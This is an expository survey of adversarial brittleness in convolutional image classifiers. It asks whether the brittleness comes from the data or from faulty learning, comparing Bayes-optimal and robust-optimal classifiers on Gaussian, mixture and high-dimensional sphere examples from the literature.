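# Why convolutional networks are easily fooled: brittle data or faulty learning

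## What brittleness is, and two places its cause could lie

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The program receives the picture as a row of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Each photograph is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions with different labels. The surface where two regions meet is the decision boundary.

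A convolutional network classifies images in layers. Each layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly every patch matches them. Later layers combine these responses, and the last one produces a score for each label. The numbers in the filters, called weights, start out random. Training measures how wrong the scores are on labelled pictures (the loss) and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, gradient descent, repeats many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the network's scores for the training pictures and has no term for how far those pictures lie from the decision boundary.

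The margin is the distance from a picture to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. Researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways. The L2 size of a change is the straight-line distance over all pixels, and the L∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel value. The most common limit in tests on CIFAR-10 is an L∞ size of 8/255 of the brightness range. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the same limit. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by that much moves the picture an L2 distance of about 1.7, although each value changes by only about 3% of the range.

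An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a classifier's answer but not a person's. A classifier is brittle if imperceptible changes to typical inputs can change its answer, and robust if only visible changes can. The size at which a change becomes visible depends on the images. For the synthetic faces in Richardson and Weiss's *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2020), an average L2 change below 1.5 left pictures almost indistinguishable from the originals, while a change of around 3 made them look quite different.

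### Discovery and first explanations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the phenomenon in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest L2 change to a picture that would make a network return a wrong label of their choice. For every network and every sample they studied, the search found a change that was hard to see. Such changes made AlexNet, a convolutional network of the time, label a whole set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich".

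Random noise did far less damage. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) made the digits barely readable but still left accuracy at 51%, whereas adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. Adversarial changes computed for one small network also made another misclassify about a fifth of the digits, while stronger random noise caused the second network no errors. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that trained networks have "blind spots" connected to the data in some non-obvious way.

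A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to near-linear behaviour in many dimensions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker can shift each of n pixel values by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift then moves the total in the same direction, and if the weights have average magnitude m, the total moves by εmn. The effect grows in proportion to n, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. Random noise has much less effect because its contributions to the total mostly cancel.

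Networks consist largely of nearly linear parts, so Goodfellow and colleagues expected a similar attack to work on them. They computed how the loss responds to each pixel and shifted every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. The sum εmn shows how tiny changes add up, but not how large the total must be to change the classification. If two classes differ a little in every pixel, the gap between their scores also grows with n, so having more dimensions doesn't help the attacker.

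These two papers are now history, but the problem persists: after more than a decade of work, Salvatore and colleagues write, networks remain "nowhere near as robust as human vision". The main countermeasure, adversarial training, also goes back to that period. In an early form it cut the error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues measured from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its usual form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

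minimise over the weights θ: the average over the data of max<sub>δ</sub> loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Here x is a picture, y is its label, and δ is any change within the permitted size. In each round, an attack takes several steps that increase the loss to find a damaging δ. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues also anticipated much of the later dispute when they noted that deep networks with enough units can represent functions that resist adversarial changes, but that a training algorithm may not find one. Whether such a function is also accurate depends on the data.

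### The most accurate classifier and the most robust one

Suppose we know the exact probability distribution of inputs and labels. Let η(x) be the probability that input x belongs to class 1 rather than class 0. The Bayes-optimal classifier outputs 1 where η(x) is at least one half and 0 elsewhere, and no rule makes fewer errors on unperturbed data. It can still make errors. For example, where η(x) is 0.7, it is wrong three times in ten.

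The robust-optimal classifier minimises adversarial risk instead of the ordinary error rate. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, define adversarial risk at radius r as the probability that the classifier gives an answer other than a randomly drawn input's label somewhere within distance r of that input. At r = 0 the two quantities are equal. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) explains that the minimiser is hard to compute because the risk at one input depends on the classifier's answers throughout the surrounding ball, so we can't choose the best answer separately at each point, as the Bayes rule does.

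The Bayes-optimal and robust-optimal rules can differ when the data form two round Gaussian clouds of unit variance, centred at μ and −μ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives formulas for both boundaries. Let π be the share of the class at μ, and q = ln[(1 − π)/π]. The Bayes-optimal boundary crosses the line between the centres at a distance q/(2‖μ‖) from the midpoint. For attacks of L2 size ε, smaller than ‖μ‖, the robust-optimal boundary crosses it at q/(2(‖μ‖ − ε)). If the classes are equal in size, q is zero and the boundaries coincide. If the class at μ makes up a tenth of the data, each centre is at distance 2 from the midpoint, and attacks have size 1, the crossing point moves from 0.55 to 1.10, towards the rare class. The robust rule therefore misclassifies more of the rare class but leaves more room around the common one.

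For small attacks, the two boundaries tend to stay close. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that within any bounded region the distance between the boundaries is at most of the order of √ε, and of the order of ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. The proof requires that data can occur everywhere and that one class overtakes the other at a definite rate across the boundary. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, found that the boundaries were also close in many worked examples. Frank also found that different robust-optimal classifiers for the same data can differ in ordinary accuracy.

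Closeness to the Bayes boundary does not make either rule robust. Zhang and colleagues prove that a classifier's adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary error of the Bayes rule by at least half, and at most all, of the sum of two terms. The first is the classifier's ordinary error beyond that of the Bayes rule. The second is the share of inputs from which a move of at most r changes its answer. The first term is zero for the Bayes-optimal classifier, so its vulnerability depends on how much of the data lies near its boundary.

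Images probably occupy only a thin surface in pixel space. No data occur away from that surface, so a Bayes-optimal rule can assign any label there without losing accuracy. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) point out in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that several Bayes-optimal rules then exist, some robust and some brittle. Because they are all equally accurate, ordinary accuracy cannot be used to choose among them.

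### What counts as a successful attack

Whether an attacker can fool a perfect classifier depends on the definition of fooling. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions in use. Let h be the classifier, c the true labelling, x the original input and x′ the altered one. An attack succeeds if the answer at x′ is

- a changed prediction: h(x′) ≠ h(x);
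- wrong for the new input: h(x′) ≠ c(x′);
- wrong for the original label: h(x′) ≠ c(x).

A perfect classifier is always right, so no attack on it can succeed under the definition that requires a wrong answer at x′. But if the truth changes between x and x′, the classifier correctly changes its answer too, and the attack counts as a success under the other two definitions.

The gap between definitions can be large for imperfect classifiers as well. Diochnos and colleagues calculate it for random strings of bits. Suppose the true answer is "yes" when five particular bits are all 1, while the learned rule requires 100 particular bits to be 1. An attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer. To make that answer wrong for the new input, the attacker needs at most six flips, which change the true answer to "yes" while the learned rule still gives "no".

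Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the three definitions nearly coincide on photographs, because good classifiers are right on most originals and a tiny change rarely alters what a picture shows. The choice of definition still matters when asking where brittleness comes from. Suggala and colleagues disregard any change that alters the answer of a reference classifier. They prove that accuracy and robustness never conflict when the reference is the Bayes-optimal rule, but that rule is then robust by definition, however close its boundary runs to the data. Richardson and Weiss instead count changed predictions and judge separately, by size and by eye, whether the change to the image is perceptible. Their definition leaves open whether an optimal classifier is brittle.

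### The question and a way to test it

Richardson and Weiss illustrate two possible causes of brittleness with two sketches. In the first, the classes have asymmetric distributions, with one class very narrow in a direction where the other is wide. The best possible boundary runs very close to the narrow class, so even a network that learned it perfectly would be brittle. In the second, a boundary with wide margins exists, but gradient descent has started from a bad point and settled on a different line that separates the classes but almost touches them. This is a learning failure, because training returns a brittle classifier even though an accurate and robust one exists for the same data.

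Photographs alone cannot show which sketch is right, because nobody knows the distribution that photographs come from. An experimenter can instead choose the distribution by writing down a probability model for each class. The Bayes-optimal classifier then follows from comparing two probabilities. The experimenter attacks this classifier and records its margin, the size of the change needed to flip its answer. The experimenter then trains a network on samples from the same models, attacks it, and compares the two margins. Because the models can supply unlimited fresh samples, the experimenter can also check whether a shortage of data is to blame. The comparison has four possible outcomes.

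| Bayes-optimal classifier | Trained network | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Neither cause is at work on these data. |
| Robust | Brittle | Learning failure: training missed an accurate, robust rule. |
| Brittle | Brittle | The data could explain the result alone, though training may make it worse. |
| Brittle | Robust | Training has departed from the optimum; the accuracy it gave up is the price of robustness. |

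Richardson and Weiss report that, for synthetic faces and digits, the optimal classifier is robust and the network is brittle. This is the most informative of the four outcomes, provided the network is accurate, because the data cannot then explain the brittleness. If both classifiers are brittle but the network's margins are far smaller than the optimal classifier's, the network has a problem of its own in addition to the one in the data.

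Showing that a classifier is robust takes more evidence than showing that it is brittle. One small change that flips the answer proves that a margin is small, but a failed attack proves little, since a better one might succeed. A claim that the optimal classifier is robust therefore needs a proof or an exact calculation of its margins. Simple distributions are appealing in large part because they make such proofs possible.

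### Three situations behind the word "inherent"

Writers who call brittleness inherent in the data may mean quite different things. They may mean that the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error, is not robust. Or they may mean something stronger, that no robust classifier is nearly as accurate.

*The Bayes-optimal classifier is robust.* In Suggala and colleagues' condition for this case, the Bayes rule gives, with probability one, the same answer everywhere within the permitted distance of an input. Accuracy and robustness then do not conflict. The team tested this on two squares in the plane, separated by a gap of width 2, with labels that are right only 70% of the time. The best rule has an error rate of 30%, but its boundary runs down the middle of the gap, at distance 1 from the nearest data. Linear classifiers trained against L∞ attacks kept the 30% error rate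 up to an attack size of 1, and could do worse beyond it. Noisy labels alone therefore do not make a classifier brittle.

*The Bayes-optimal classifier is brittle, but a robust one exists that is nearly as accurate.* Take inputs spread evenly along a line of length 1. Class A has probability 0.99 except in 100 evenly spaced strips, which together hold 1% of the inputs. Inside the strips, class B has probability 0.9. The Bayes-optimal rule predicts B inside the strips and A elsewhere, and it errs on 1.09% of inputs. But every input lies within 0.005 of a strip, so a shift of that size can change the prediction anywhere. A rule that always predicts A errs on 1.89% of inputs, and no shift can change its prediction. Zhang and colleagues build their proofs on the same choice between erasing a small region, which lowers accuracy, and keeping it, which lowers robustness.

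*No accurate classifier is robust.* If inputs of opposite classes commonly lie closer together than the attacker's reach, any classifier that labels both correctly must change its answer somewhere between them, and the attacker can exploit that change. More data or better training cannot help then. Zhang and colleagues prove that part of the loss caused by an attack can remain even for someone who knows the distribution completely. In the worst cases they consider, this part shrinks as the attack radius shrinks, either in proportion or more slowly. Their result assumes data spread over the whole input space, so it does not provide a figure for photographs.

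### What hangs on the answer

Better training might remove brittleness if a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust but current training fails to find it. If no such classifier exists, designers can only choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether the cause lies mainly in the geometry of the data or in the architecture of the networks.

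A learning failure can have several causes. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known methods give brittle classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argue against the first by pointing to people, who recognise objects with few errors and seem robust. They argue against the second by proving that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify it, given unlimited computing time.

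The third possibility is that the data determine a robust classifier but practical training methods cannot find it. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task in which a simple linear rule is accurate and easy to learn, and a modest number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier. But any algorithm that works from averages over the data, as gradient descent and most other common methods do, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension to find a robust rule. The failure in this task therefore lies in learning, and no practical training method of that kind could fix it. The task is artificial, with the two classes hidden in a random subspace of Gaussian noise, and the proof does not establish whether photographs pose the same difficulty.

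## Gaussian clouds: when the most accurate classifier is itself brittle

Gaussian distributions are the simplest models for comparing accuracy and robustness, because the Bayes-optimal classifier and its margins have exact formulas. A Gaussian puts most of its probability in a cloud around a mean, and its covariance matrix sets how wide the cloud is in each direction. Richardson and Weiss prove three theorems about such clouds and mixtures of them. Two give conditions under which the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust, and the third gives conditions under which it is brittle. In all three, margins are L2 distances and the two classes are equally common, so the optimal classifier picks the class with the higher density at the input.

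### Equal clouds, with the boundary halfway between

Suppose both classes are round Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, and let d be the vector from one mean to the other. Theorem 1 states that if σ is much smaller than the length ‖d‖, then for almost all inputs no change smaller than ‖d‖/2 alters the optimal classifier's answer. The density of a round Gaussian depends only on the distance to its mean, so the optimal boundary is the plane halfway between the two means. This reduces the proof to one dimension, an input's position along the line joining the means. On that line the classes form two narrow bell curves with centres ‖d‖ apart, so nearly every input is about ‖d‖/2 from the boundary.

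The result does not depend on the number of dimensions, because the noise along the line between the means has standard deviation σ however many dimensions there are. The total noise does grow with the number of pixels. In 49,152 dimensions, the size of a 128 × 128 colour picture, a typical sample lies about 222σ from its mean, but that distance is spread over all directions. Richardson and Weiss illustrate this with two photographs of faces as the means and noisy copies of them as the data. An attacker has to change a picture visibly to fool the optimal classifier, but much smaller changes fool a convolutional network trained on the same pictures.

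Theorem 1 gives the size of the margin but doesn't determine whether a change of that size is visible. Accuracy depends on the ratio of ‖d‖ to σ, so it can be high even when ‖d‖, which alone sets the margin, is small. For example, if two clouds have centres 0.02 apart and a σ of 0.001, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate with a margin of only 0.01.

Real images of one kind do not form a round cloud, so Theorem 2 uses a more flexible model, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). A factor analyzer is a Gaussian shaped like a slightly thickened flat sheet. To draw a sample, one picks a short list of random numbers z, computes the point μ + Az on the sheet, and adds independent noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel. The matrix A has only a few columns, which set the directions and widths of the sheet. An MFA uses many of these sheets to cover a curved surface.

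Theorem 2 assumes that every patch has the same σ and that all the matrices A have the same singular values, so the sheets have the same widths along their main axes. Let d now be the shortest distance between a sheet of one class and a sheet of the other, with both sheets extended infinitely. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two sheets of about ten dimensions almost never meet, so d is almost never zero. As σ approaches zero, no change smaller than d/2 alters the classification of almost any input.

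The proof starts from the log density of an input x under one patch. Up to a constant, it is

−min<sub>z</sub> [ ‖μ + Az − x‖²/(2σ²) + ‖z‖²/2 ] − ½ log det(I + AᵀA/σ²)

The first term contains the squared distance from x to the sheet, divided by σ², and it outweighs the other terms as σ shrinks. The last term depends only on σ and the singular values, so it is the same for both classes and cancels. The optimal classifier therefore picks the nearest sheet. An input from class 1 lies almost on its own sheet and at least d away from every sheet of class 2. A change of size δ alters each of these distances by at most δ, so the input's own sheet stays nearest if δ is below d/2. To extend the argument from single patches to mixtures, Richardson and Weiss also assume that patches within a class barely overlap, and that a change smaller than d/2 does not move an input from one patch of its class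 to another.

Of these conditions, equal noise matters most. If the sheets had different widths, the last terms would no longer cancel, but the boundary would still approach the middle as σ shrinks, because the difference between those terms would grow no faster than log(1/σ) while the distance term grows like 1/σ². If the sheets instead have different noise levels, σ₁ and σ₂, and both shrink in a fixed ratio, the optimal classifier measures the distance to each sheet in units of that sheet's noise. The boundary then divides the gap between the sheets in the ratio σ₁ to σ₂. When σ₁ is a hundredth of σ₂, the boundary lies only d/101 from class 1's sheet.

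### A narrow class beside a wide one

Richardson and Weiss take this imbalance to its limit in a lemma about two Gaussians, which assumes that class 2 has some spread in every direction. As σ₁, the standard deviation of class 1 in the direction where it varies least, approaches zero, almost every input from class 1 comes arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary.

When an input moves along that direction with its other coordinates fixed, both log densities are quadratic functions of its position t, so the boundary lies at the roots of a quadratic equation. As σ₁ shrinks, the terms with 1/σ₁² dominate and both roots converge on the mean of class 1. Inputs from class 1 cluster around the same value, so a tiny step takes them across the boundary. A step of several σ₁ makes an input almost impossible under class 1 but hardly changes its density under class 2.

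Theorem 3 extends the lemma to mixtures of Gaussians. If the narrow components of each class are paired with a wide component in the other class, almost any input is close to the optimal boundary. Richardson and Weiss later use this result to build a brittle version of their image datasets. The theorem also counts against the idea that a classifier becomes robust by modelling everything about the images in each class, rather than only the features that separate the classes. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses the true model of both classes and can still be brittle.

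An appendix to the same paper shows that the effect does not require Gaussian distributions. Suppose a list of features describes each image, and each feature takes one of, say, 256 levels. If one feature almost always has the same level in class 1, and class 2 gives every combination of levels some probability, then almost every image in class 1 is one level away from the optimal boundary. For example, suppose all the cat pictures in a collection come from a camera with a dead pixel that always reads 0, and all the dog pictures come from other cameras. Changing that pixel to 1 in a cat picture makes the picture impossible under the cat distribution. It is still possible, though extremely improbable, under the dog distribution, so the optimal classifier answers "dog". The same happens when the feature is only nearly constant, provided that class 1 gives the altered picture a much lower probability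 than class 2 does.

Both versions assume that the other class can occur everywhere, however rarely. The optimal classifier must give some answer for a cat picture with a repaired pixel, and it decides by comparing two probabilities that are both practically zero. A classifier that answered "cat" there would lose almost no accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### One example in 1 and in 100 dimensions

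The accuracy a robust rule must give up depends on how often the wide class produces inputs near the narrow one. The following example is a new calculation, not a published result. Both classes are equally common and centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the narrow class and 1 for the wide class.

In one dimension, the two densities are equal at a distance b from the centre, where

b² = 2 ln(1/0.01) / (1/0.01² − 1/1²) = 9.21/9,999

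This gives b ≈ 0.030. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels inputs within 0.030 of the centre "narrow" and all others "wide", and it errs on 1.3% of inputs. Every typical member of the narrow class is less than 0.031 from the boundary. Moving the boundary out to 0.5 would protect these inputs but would misclassify the 38% of the wide class that lies within 0.5 of the centre.

In one dimension, robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. Frank gives a formula for the robust-optimal boundary between two Gaussians with equal means, which puts the boundary at 0.130 for attacks of size 0.1. This rule misclassifies 5.2% of unaltered inputs, four times as many as the Bayes-optimal rule, but an attack raises its error rate only to 9.2%, compared with 55% for the Bayes-optimal rule.

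If each input instead has 100 independent coordinates with the same standard deviations as before, a sample's distance from the centre is the square root of a sum of 100 squares, which typically deviates by only 7%. Members of the narrow class therefore lie at a radius of about 0.1 and members of the wide class at about 10. The formula for b² gains a factor of 100, so the optimal boundary is a sphere of radius 0.30. This is only about 0.2 from the narrow class, although the space between 0.1 and 10 is practically empty. A boundary at radius 5 leaves both classes a margin of about 5 and still makes almost no errors.

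| Dimensions | Answer "narrow" within | Error without attack | L2 size of attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 (Bayes-optimal) | 1.3% | 0.1 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.130 (robust-optimal) | 5.2% | 0.1 | 9.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 19% | 0.1 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.30 (Bayes-optimal) | below 10⁻¹²⁰ | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 5 | below 10⁻¹³ | 1 | below 10⁻⁸ |

An attack of size 1 in 100 dimensions changes each coordinate by 0.1 if the attacker spreads it evenly, so the attacks in the two halves of the table are comparable. In 100 dimensions, the Bayes-optimal rule misclassifies the whole narrow class under such an attack. The rule with radius 5 misclassifies almost nothing, and its extra errors on unaltered inputs are too rare for any test to detect. A brittle Bayes-optimal classifier therefore does not prove that accuracy requires brittleness. The lemma of Richardson and Weiss applies equally in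 one dimension and in 100, but robustness noticeably reduces accuracy only in the one-dimensional case.

In one dimension too, a robust classifier can be almost as accurate as the optimal one if the wide component is rare. Suppose that only one in a thousand members of class 2 comes from the wide Gaussian and the rest lie far away. The optimal boundary moves out only from 0.030 to 0.048, because the rarity of the component enters the formula through a logarithm. These few samples are therefore enough to keep the optimal classifier brittle. A boundary at 0.5 ignores them and is robust, yet it now misclassifies only 0.04% of class 2.

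Suggala and colleagues would not call the Bayes-optimal rule brittle in any of these cases, because they disregard changes to an input that alter the rule's answer. In their view, an input that has become more probable under the other class should get the new label. The 100-dimensional example shows a problem with this view. At radius 0.4, an input is more than 10¹⁴⁰ times as probable under the wide class as under the narrow one. Yet the wide class produces an input that close to the centre with a probability below 10⁻¹¹⁰. Anyone who finds an input there and knows that attackers exist should conclude that someone has altered a member of the narrow class.

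To find out whether any robust and accurate classifier exists, one has to look at the distances between members of opposite classes, and not at the Bayes-optimal boundary. If two inputs with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker with reach ε can move both to the point halfway between them, where every classifier gets one of them wrong. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, turn this observation into an exact formula for two equally common classes:

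lowest possible error under attack = ½ (1 − D<sub>ε</sub>)

Here D<sub>ε</sub> is the smallest share of each class left unpaired when members of opposite classes can be matched only if they are at most 2ε apart. In the one-dimensional example with attacks of size 0.1, at most about 18% of each class can be paired, which gives the error rate of 9.2% in the table. In 100 dimensions, members of opposite classes are about 10 apart. Hardly any can be paired until ε approaches 5, so a nearly perfect robust classifier must exist for all smaller attacks. If all members can be paired, no classifier does better under attack than a coin toss.

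### The best rule when attacks are expected

For two round clouds with means at μ and −μ, the Bayes-optimal and robust-optimal boundaries given by the earlier formulas coincide when the classes are equally common and differ when they are not. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that the robust-optimal formula for L2 attacks of size ε is the Bayes-optimal one with ‖μ‖ replaced by ‖μ‖ − ε. This is because the attacker's best move against a flat boundary is to push every input straight towards it by ε. That has the same effect as moving both means ε closer to the boundary, so the best flat boundary under attack is the ordinary optimal boundary for two clouds that lie closer together.

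Dobriban and colleagues show that a curved boundary can't do better. They use the classical fact that, of all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when it grows by ε in every direction. An attack enlarges the region where a classifier is wrong about a class in this same way. The proof replaces both error regions of an arbitrary classifier with half-spaces of the same probabilities, then shows that the two half-spaces together cover the whole space. A flat boundary can therefore match any classifier both with and without an attack.

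One of their examples has ‖μ‖ = 1, 20% of inputs in the class at μ, and attacks of size 0.5. The Bayes-optimal threshold along the line between the means is 0.69, and the robust-optimal one is 1.39. From their formulas, the Bayes-optimal rule errs on 11.2% of unaltered inputs and 20.8% of attacked ones. Always naming the common class would do better under attack, with an error rate of 20%. The robust-optimal rule errs on 13.7% of unaltered inputs and 18.6% of attacked ones. The boundary moves towards the rare class because more of the inputs that an attacker can just push across it belong to the common class. No training method, amount of data or network can avoid this trade-off, because it applies even to the best possible rules.

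In another of their examples, three classes have means at −μ, 0 and μ on a line, and the middle class holds 30% of the data, slightly less than each of the others. The Bayes-optimal rule assigns an interval around 0 to the middle class. A rule that never predicts the middle class can be more robust, because an attacker can exploit both boundaries of that interval. As ε grows, the robust-optimal rule can jump from predicting all three classes to predicting only the outer two.

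Equal class sizes no longer guarantee that the most accurate rule and the robust-optimal rule agree if the attacker's perturbation is limited in L∞ size. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) studies two Gaussian clouds that share a covariance matrix and need not be round. When the coordinates are independent, the two rules coincide only if the means differ by the same amount, at least 2ε, in every coordinate where they differ at all. Real data are unlikely to satisfy this condition. For round clouds, the robust-optimal rule ignores every coordinate in which the means differ by less than 2ε and gives the others less weight than the most accurate rule does.

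Protecting a classifier against attacks can still reduce its accuracy only slightly. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that for equal classes and small attacks of size ε, the loss grows at most in proportion to ε². For means at ±(1.5, 2, 4), a variance of 3 in each coordinate and attacks of size 1, protection raises the error rate on unaltered inputs from 0.32% to 0.39%. They note that practical training methods rarely get this close to perfect accuracy when they aim for robustness, which points towards a failure of learning. But their classes share one covariance matrix, so the result doesn't cover a narrow class beside a wide one. The constant in front of ε² can also be large when the data vary very little in some direction.

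The boundary can move a long way when the variances differ. The two boundaries stay within ε of each other in all of Frank's examples except the one with two Gaussians of equal mean. If those Gaussians have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the boundary moves by more than ten times the size of the attack, according to Frank's formula. This is compatible with the bound Morris and colleagues prove, because a shift of order ε can include a large constant factor.

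Classifiers that achieve the lowest possible error rate under attack on the same data can still differ in ordinary accuracy. In Frank's example, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the probability of class 1 is 1/4 to the left of 0 and 3/4 to the right. The Bayes-optimal rule switches its answer at 0 and errs on 25% of inputs. For attacks of size 0.2, every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 gives the same error rate under attack, 40%. On unaltered inputs, the error rate rises from 25% with a threshold at 0 to 30% with a threshold at −0.2 or 0.2. Someone who trained for robustness and arrived at 0.2 would see accuracy fall by five percentage points and might blame robustness, although a threshold at 0 would have been just as robust with no loss of accuracy. A drop in accuracy after adversarial training therefore does not by itself show that the data make a trade-off unavoidable.

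### Robustness depends on how distance is measured

All these results assume a fixed way of measuring the distance between inputs. Suppose two classes differ only in one coordinate, where their means are 2 apart, and we divide that coordinate by 100 in every input. The best classifier can undo the division, so it is as accurate as before, but its margins shrink to a hundredth of their former size.

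Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, make the general point that an invertible transformation of the inputs leaves the lowest possible error unchanged, because a classifier can reverse the transformation and apply the old rule. But the transformation changes the distances between inputs, which changes the error under attack.

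The main example starts with inputs spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 in n dimensions. The label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. The optimal classifier makes no errors, and an L∞ attacker, who can change each coordinate by up to ε, can fool it on only a fraction 2ε of inputs. An invertible map then rearranges the cube so that the label depends on whether the sum of all coordinates exceeds n/2, while the inputs remain evenly spread. The optimal classifier still makes no errors, but the attacker can now fool it on a fraction of at least 1 − 1/(4nε²) of inputs by shifting every coordinate by ε in the same direction. For the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image and an ε of 8/255, this fraction is at least 92%, compared with 6% before the rearrangement.

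The rearrangement barely changes the average L2 distance from an input to the boundary, which is 0.25 before and about 0.23 after. The second classifier is brittle only against an attacker who may change every coordinate a little. Whether such a change should count as small depends on what people notice.

Ding and colleagues also altered real images while keeping them easy to recognise. When they rounded every pixel of the MNIST digits to black or white, a training method with a mathematical guarantee produced a network with 97.65% accuracy and an error rate of at most 3% under attack. On the original digits, the same method could guarantee only 37.7%. Rounding cannot be reversed, but it shows how much the representation matters. If every pixel is 0 or 1, a classifier can undo any L∞ attack smaller than 0.5 by rounding again, so any accurate classifier of such digits has an equally accurate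 robust version. On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues found that even gamma correction, a routine adjustment of brightness, changed how robust adversarially trained networks were. Photographs of the same objects taken in different light may therefore differ in how much robustness they allow.

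## Spheres and cubes: arguments from high dimension

For round Gaussian clouds, the best classifier has the same margin in ten dimensions as in ten thousand, but another group of theorems, most from 2018, ties brittleness to the number of dimensions. These theorems rest on concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny.

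### Almost every point is near the equator

On a globe of radius 1, the northern half and a band reaching 0.1 south of the equator together cover 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions, the same two regions cover about 99%. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. A point's height above or below the equator is one of these coordinates, so it is typically about 0.045 too.

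By the isoperimetric inequality, a half-sphere has the least area within a given distance of it among all sets that cover half the sphere. More generally, the concentration function α(ε) of a space is the largest share of the space that can lie farther than ε from a set covering at least half of it. A space is concentrated if α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows. For the unit sphere in n dimensions, α(ε) is at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

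For a classifier, the set can be the inputs it gets wrong, or those it gives some other label. If that set is not tiny, most inputs are close to it.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this idea on data with a known perfect classifier. One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The perfect classifier compares an input's distance from the centre with a threshold, such as 1.15. With that threshold, an attacker has to move an input by 0.15 to change the answer. No classifier can guarantee more for both classes, because the spheres are only 0.3 apart.

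The team trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it by repeatedly moving an input in a direction that raised the loss and returning it to its original radius. Every point on the path therefore belonged to the original class, so a changed answer was an error under any definition. On the inner sphere, the attack found an error at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

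Gilmer and colleagues prove a bound that links the two measurements. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, then

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share μ of a bell curve lies. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they form a single cap around a pole. But most of the sphere lies near the equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of the sphere extends to within 0.10 of the equator. To double this distance, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about two in a million. The team trained 60 networks of three designs and attacked them at several stages of training. Where the error rates were high enough to measure, the distances were close to the limit.

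On this dataset, explaining why networks are brittle therefore means explaining why they make any errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues studied this with a simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. Its equation is α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. It met this condition when trained on 50 million points, but with one million, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients ended up outside the range. The effects of the wrong coefficients cancelled out on typical inputs, and the team put the error rate at 10⁻¹¹ or less, but an attacker could still find errors.

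In another run, training began from a perfect solution, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, because the loss rewards confidence on typical inputs and does not directly measure accuracy. This is a clear failure of learning, since training moved the network away from a perfect solution.

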